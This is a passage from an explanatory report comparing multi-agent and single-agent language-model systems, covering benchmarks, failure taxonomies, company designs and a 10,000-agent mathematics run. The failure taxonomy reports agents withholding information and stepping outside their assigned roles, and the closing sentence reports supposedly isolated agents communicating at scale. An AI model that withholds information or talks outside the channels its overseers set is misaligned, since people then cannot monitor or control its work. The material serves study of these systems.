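The small team therefore matched a model four times the size on GAIA, with a quarter of the waiting time. But the single 8B agent answered only two fewer of the 165 questions correctly, so most of the team's success there came from tools and reasoning.

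The team's big leads over the single 8B agent were on AIME and GPQA, where the workers did almost nothing. With reasoning switched on, the orchestrator made no tool calls on AIME and five on GPQA. A structured memory mattered more. This was a short record of the plan and the results so far that the orchestrator read instead of the full history. Without it, the team's AIME score fell to 36.7%, below the single agent's. The memory also kept the prompts short, which helps explain the speed. A single agent could keep the same kind of record, but Żywot and colleagues did not test this.

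The two studies differ on which role needs the stronger model. With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the orchestrator, Żywot and colleagues found almost no difference on GAIA between workers with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models, teams with strong workers scored higher than teams with a strong orchestrator in all three model families, but only by two to five points.

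### Dividing a tax decision among workers

In most of these experiments, adding agents also changes the instructions, the tools or the amount of work. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, kept the work constant and changed only how many workers shared it. The task is to determine the value-added tax (VAT) on a sale, which takes five decisions: the kind of product, which country's tax applies, the rate, whether an exemption applies, and whether the seller or the customer must account for the tax. An ordinary program passes results between the workers and checks their format. The test used 40 invented cases, with five runs of each.

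| Set-up | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 |

Accuracy seems to peak at two or three workers, but none of the four comparisons that Santos planned in advance is significant after correction for multiple tests. One compared the two-worker team with a single agent whose longer prompt brought its token use close to the team's. The agent scored 76.5% and the team scored 6.5 points higher, with an interval from 2.5 points lower to 16.5 points higher. Santos estimates that confirming effects of this size would take about 90 cases.

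Dividing the work reduced errors and changed where they occurred. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong runs made their first error in deciding which country's tax applied, while none did with two workers. With five, 39 of the 46 wrong runs went wrong only at the last decision, where one worker had to reconcile four records it had not written.

Handing over records also let mistakes spread. When Santos replaced one record with a false one in the correct format, accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points with two or more. The single agent's accuracy fell by 19.5 points, but this drop looks smaller because the agent had already written the rest of its answer when the false record was inserted.

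A single worker achieved the highest score in the study, 88.0%, when Santos forced its first attempt to time out and the worker started again. This run used 2.9 times the worker's usual number of tokens. Santos suggests that the restart worked like generating several complete answers and keeping one that passed the checks. This comparison was not planned, but it raises the possibility that repeating the whole task is a better use of tokens than dividing it.

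### What makes a task divisible

A task divides well if its parts can start without one another's results and each worker needs only a little information from the others. Most parts of the VAT task can't start without earlier results. Suppose a German firm sells €10,000 of consulting to a VAT-registered business in France. An agent has to classify the sale as a service before it can work out that French VAT applies. Then one worker could look up the rate, which is 20%, while another checks for exemptions. The last decision, which depends on all the earlier ones, is that the French business accounts for the €2,000 itself and the German firm charges no VAT. Only two of the five decisions can overlap, so even with instant communication, five workers would only cut the job from five steps to four.

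The second test is easy to fail by accident. The worker making the last decision needs the €10,000 figure to calculate the tax. In Santos's first attempt, that worker's input left out the invoice amounts, so it received them only if an earlier worker happened to repeat them. The two-worker team failed on cases that needed an amount, and Santos had to fix the input and rerun the whole sweep.

Processing 100 invoices that each require five decisions is easy to divide among agents if the work is split by invoice rather than by type of decision. A single agent would make 500 decisions in a row, whereas 100 agents, each handling one complete invoice, would make five each and would not need to communicate.

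Jwalapuram and colleagues built a test in which a model reads share prices and several investors' trades, then works out which investor could have reached a profit target first. The steps for each investor have to happen in order, but the investors are independent of one another. The researchers designed one team by hand, giving each investor one agent to find the prices and another to do the calculations, and using ordinary code to compare the results. This team offered the best balance of accuracy and cost except with GPT-4o. The systems that designed their own teams did worse than a five-way vote on the same task, so a divisible task is not enough if the team divides it badly.

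A single rule can make the invoices depend on one another again. In the European Union, a small firm selling goods to consumers in other member states can charge its own country's VAT until those sales pass €10,000 a year, and then has to charge the VAT of the customer's country. The tax on the sixtieth invoice then depends on the total of the first 59, which a worker with only that invoice cannot know. A few lines of code can solve this by adding up the sales in order and giving each worker the running total with its invoice, so the workers don't need to read one another's invoices.

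## Failure logs, company reports and very large runs

Most teams of agents in everyday use never go through a controlled experiment. The people who run them have transcripts, internal test scores and the finished work. These records reveal problems that don't appear in a benchmark score, and some cover runs far larger than any experiment described so far. But they seldom show whether a single agent would have done better or worse on the same budget, because usually nobody ran one for comparison.

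### What goes wrong in a run

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT, Magentic-One and AG2. The tasks ranged from programming and mathematics to questions that need web or file tools. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the systems were tested on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

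Six experts built a list of failure types by reading about 150 transcripts, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and naming problems as they found them. Three annotators then labelled 15 transcripts in batches of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each batch. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. That is high, but they had just settled the definitions among themselves.

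OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it reported.

| Group | Failure modes, with their share of all recorded failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps 15.7%, not recognising when to stop 12.4%, disobeying the task 11.8%, losing the conversation history 2.8%, disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
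| Coordination between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%, drifting from the task 7.4%, not asking for clarification 6.8%, restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent 1.9%, withholding information 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking wrongly 9.1%, checking partly or not at all 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% |

In one example of withheld information, an agent in charge of a phone service had information about the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervising agent. The supervising agent didn't request it, and the logins kept failing. In a verification failure, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but failed when run, because nothing had tested it against the rules of chess.

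Most of the 14 failure modes can also occur in a single agent. It can repeat itself, forget the task or skip a check, for example. Only three modes clearly need a second agent: ignoring another agent, withholding information and stepping outside a role. Together they account for about 4% of the recorded failures. Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how the team is organised rather than from the limits of its members, but the percentages can't establish this without transcripts of single agents on the same tasks.

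The number of failure modes depended heavily on the model. In 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama-7B, a small and dated model, the average run showed eight of the 14 failure modes, compared with three with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The framework also affected the failures, particularly those involving when a conversation ended. With the same Qwen model, ChatDev failed to detect that it was finished in 94 runs out of 100 and stopped too early in one. MetaGPT, which follows a fixed sequence of documents, failed to detect the end in three runs but stopped too early in 47.

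Successful runs also contain failures. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. They describe two failure modes, not recognising when to stop and withholding information, as especially damaging because they appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. However, the published percentages match about 22 successful runs and 38 failed ones. If so, not recognising when to stop would have occurred in four failed runs and no successful ones, a split that chance alone would produce about 15% of the time.

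Failure counts also depend on who identifies the failures. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate 1,828 transcripts, more than half of them from the same collection. Two people checked 45 of the transcripts and found 21 more failures, only five of which both had noticed. Some failures have little to do with reasoning or teamwork. *MASLab* (2025) ran the AgentVerse framework on Qwen-2.5-14B and found that more than half of the errors on MMLU-Pro and MATH came from replies in the wrong format.

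The list also fits some teams better than others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps and lost conversation history are problems for agents that share one process, and don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps a private context. Teams whose agents have private contexts have other problems, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs.

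### How much repairs helped

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems. In AG2, the original setup used two agents to solve mathematics problems, and one of the agents could run Python. One repair gave the pair a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The other replaced the pair with a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. In ChatDev, one repair tightened the role descriptions, for example by allowing only a senior agent to close a discussion. The other sent work back for revision, up to a limit, until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied every review.

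| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 arithmetic word problems | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, same problems | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, 32 requests for programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short Python functions) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

In AG2, adding a third agent helped no more than improving the prompt for the original two, and with GPT-4 it helped much less. Extra rounds of review look more useful in ChatDev, but the gain of 15.6 percentage points came from five more programs out of 32. The new structure also used more computation, and Cemri and colleagues did not compare it with a single agent given the same number of attempts. They describe the gains as too small to make the systems reliable.

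### Finding the agent and step at fault

Before fixing a team of agents, a developer has to know which agent went wrong and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can identify this from a transcript. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

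Three experts applied this definition to 184 failures from 127 systems. All but one of the systems were teams that a program had designed, each for a single question. The exception was Magentic-One. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations, and the three then debated the doubtful cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the transcript in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by having it repeatedly choose which half contained the error. Giving it everything at once worked best for identifying the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step worked best for identifying the step where the error occurred, with 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would identify the right agent 21% of the time and the right step 12% of the time,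 so the best methods were well above chance for the agent but only slightly above it for the step.

The decisive error was harder to find in longer transcripts. The teams designed by program took at most ten steps, while Magentic-One's transcripts ran to as many as 130, and on the longest of these every method found the exact step close to 0% of the time. Adding agents or rounds makes transcripts longer, so it is likely to make errors harder to find. The methods did better over many runs than on single ones, and all three correctly picked Magentic-One's web browser agent as the one that most often made the decisive error.

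The main tests used GPT-4o, and neither o1 nor DeepSeek R1 did consistently better. Current models may be much more capable at attributing failures. The expert labels would still be a problem, because several agents often make mistakes in the same run and people can reasonably disagree about which was worst. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this by collecting three experts' views of each of 289 runs, which took 346 hours.

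### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published apparently opposite advice a day apart. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the Research feature of its assistant Claude. A lead agent plans the work and starts subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each subagent searches the web in its own context and returns its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents, and a final agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

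A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. This is a relative gain, which could mean, for example, a rise from 40% to 76%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

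Much of the advantage comes from using more computation, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If the same ratios held in the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

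These figures don't show what one agent could have done with the same number of tokens. Anthropic argues that a single context window eventually fills up, so splitting the work lets a system use more tokens than one agent could. That limit is real, but there are other ways around it, such as clearing old material from the context. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best team design beat a single agent by 9% on a similar web research benchmark, which suggests that a gain of 90% is unusual.

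Starting more subagents did not help by itself. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions, and the subagents distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's prompt: one agent to find a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research with clearly divided responsibilities.

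### Cognition's objection

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) named AutoGen among the libraries that he said encourage the wrong way of building agents. His example is a request to copy Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent is assigned the background and another the bird. The first mistakenly produces something like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that doesn't move like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two.

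Giving both subagents the full request would prevent the misunderstanding but not every conflict. The bird and the background could still come out in different visual styles, because each subagent makes small decisions that the other can't see. Yan drew two principles from this: agents should share their full histories, and actions carry implicit decisions that may conflict. He recommended having one agent work through the task in order, with another model compressing its history if the task became very long. He was still making this case in September 2025, in a discussion published as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

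The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does, and that teams of agents are poorly suited to work where the agents need the same context or depend on one another. Yan noted that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used subagents to answer questions but not to write code.

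The two cases differ in whether the agents are reading or writing. If five subagents each look up a different company's board, a mistake about one company doesn't affect the other four lists. If five subagents each write part of a program, one may store dates as text while another expects numbers, so the parts work separately but fail when combined. Five writers form ten pairs that could conflict in this way, and 100 writers form 4,950, whereas each extra reader adds one more report.

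### Where both companies stand now

Anthropic's 2026 guidance keeps the same orchestrator design. Cognition has changed its position more. Yan's *Multi-Agents* (2026) reports that the company now runs several kinds of agent team, nearly all of which still have a single writer.

In the simplest setup, a second agent reviews Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. The two agents then go back and forth until they fix most of the bugs, sometimes finding new ones in each cycle. Cognition found that the reviewer works best when it has seen none of the writer's history. This reverses Yan's first principle, though for an agent that only reads. A reviewer with a fresh context can question decisions the writer took for granted, and it doesn't have to reason over hours of accumulated text. The bug counts don't show how many of these problems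 the original agent would have caught if asked to look again.

Another arrangement lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one when it gets stuck. This worked poorly when the cheaper model was Cognition's SWE-1.5, which was bad at judging when to ask and what to ask. It worked better between strong models from different companies, with each question going to whichever model was better at that kind of work.

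For larger jobs, Cognition has also begun to use a manager agent that splits the work among child agents and combines their results. Managers tended to give over-detailed instructions about code they hadn't read, and to write as if the child agents had the same context. Child agents didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to other agents unless Cognition had built in a way to do so. Yan calls networks of freely negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

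He makes a partial exception for some widely publicised projects of 2026, in which large numbers of agents wrote a 200,000-line web browser and a 100,000-line C compiler, or ran more than 10,000 iterations to improve a script for training language models. All of them had a simple test of success. For example, an automated test can check after every change whether a compiler turns an existing program into one that works. A failing test can also reveal that two agents' changes conflict. Most software has no such test for whether a design is sensible or a feature is what the customer wanted.

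### Kimi's agent swarm

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open models, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to divide work. The model acts as an orchestrator that can start up to 100 subagents without predefined roles, which together make up to 1,500 tool calls. By late 2026, Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page gave limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, not the subagents. An orchestrator that gets poor results from delegation may learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. One that is rewarded for delegating may start many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. To prevent both problems, Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator for starting subagents, for the share of assigned subtasks they finished, and for the quality of the final result. It reduced the first two rewards to zero over the course of training.

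Moonshot measures time in critical steps. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + largest number of steps by any subagent).

Suppose an orchestrator takes two steps to plan and starts four subagents, which need 10, 12, 15 and 30 steps. The system takes 69 steps in all but 32 critical steps, which are the two planning steps plus the 30 steps of the longest job. Adding a fifth subagent with a new job saves no time. Splitting the 30-step job into two jobs of 15 steps cuts the number of critical steps to 17.

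According to the Kimi K2.5 announcement, the swarm needed a third to less than a quarter as many critical steps as a single agent to reach a given level of performance on broad searches, making it up to 4.5 times faster. This shortens the wait for a result, but total computation may stay the same or rise.

Accuracy improved by less. In Moonshot's tests on BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% as an ordinary single agent, 74.9% as a single agent that discarded old context and 78.4% as a swarm. Discarding old context therefore achieved four-fifths of the swarm's gain without any subagents. The swarm's remaining 3.5-point lead came from a comparison with unequal budgets, since each subagent could take up to 100 steps of its own.

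The tasks that Moonshot recommends for a swarm on its Kimi website are easy to split into separate parts. In one, the user wants the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 specialist subjects. The orchestrator defines the subjects and gives each to a different subagent. Moonshot says the design avoids groupthink. In this example the subagents have no common answer to converge on, so they face little of the pressure to agree that agents face in a debate.

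### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest run with a published account solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had asked whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, and there was a $1 million prize for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can do so when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

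OpenAI used an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message one another. OpenAI gave different groups different unsolved problems, then divided the work further by the answer each group should aim for. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. OpenAI also encouraged the groups to try varied approaches.

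OpenAI's staff changed the plan as results came in. One of the easier problems was a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful findings from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

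The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and succeeded about 88 hours after the first agents started. People chose the targets, moved the agents and decided when groups should learn of each other's results, so the work was far from fully autonomous. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

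The 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes effort sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. That is an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent, or roughly 48,000 output tokens per message, so the agents evidently spent most of their effort working rather than talking to each other. By contrast, in an all-to-all debate among 10,000 agents with answers of only 400 tokens, each agent would have to read four million tokens per round, and the whole team 40 billion.

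OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the tokens for the Navier–Stokes problem would cost $6.5 million.

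Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but they don't have to trust the agents' reasoning. Since this check came at the end, the agents had to judge most of their unfinished arguments by other means.

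The account shows that a very large team can produce a correct answer to an extremely hard question, which no experiment with ten agents could have shown. It does not establish how many agents the proof needed, because OpenAI did not run the same model on the same problem with 100 agents, or with one agent and 130 billion tokens. The number of agents, the model, the hints from the Euler solution and the prompts also all changed during the effort.

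### Why a search can use thousands of agents when a debate cannot

In debates on exam questions, most of the benefit comes from the first few agents. A debate has to settle on one answer without knowing which is right, so an extra agent helps only if it improves the group's choice. A run of 10,000 agents can still make sense in a search with a reliable check, because one success is enough, however many other agents fail.

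Suppose each agent works separately and has a 0.1% chance of finding a valid proof. With ten agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. In general it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

for *N* agents that each succeed with probability *p*. Voting would be useless here, since even in the largest team only about ten agents would have the right answer. A debate would have to let those ten persuade thousands of others. A proof checker simply accepts the valid proof and rejects the rest.

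The check has to be extremely accurate. If it accepts 1% of invalid proofs, only about 9% of the proofs that pass are valid, because invalid attempts far outnumber valid ones. Adding agents would then increase false and real successes in the same proportion. ChatDev's reviewers, which passed the broken chess program because it compiled, would be too inaccurate for a search on this scale.

Agents can also help one another in a search in ways they can't on an exam question. A large proof contains smaller results that different agents can work on at the same time. When one agent proves a result, the others can use it without repeating the work, and they can also avoid approaches that have already failed. In a debate, by contrast, every agent has usually attempted the whole question already.

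The formula's assumption that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success is optimistic. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, *p* is zero and adding copies will not help, just as all 67 models in Chen's study failed on the same mathematics problems. Copies of one model may also keep trying the same few ideas, so it makes sense to give groups different starting points and limit what passes between them. Keeping agents apart can be difficult in practice. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a large scale.
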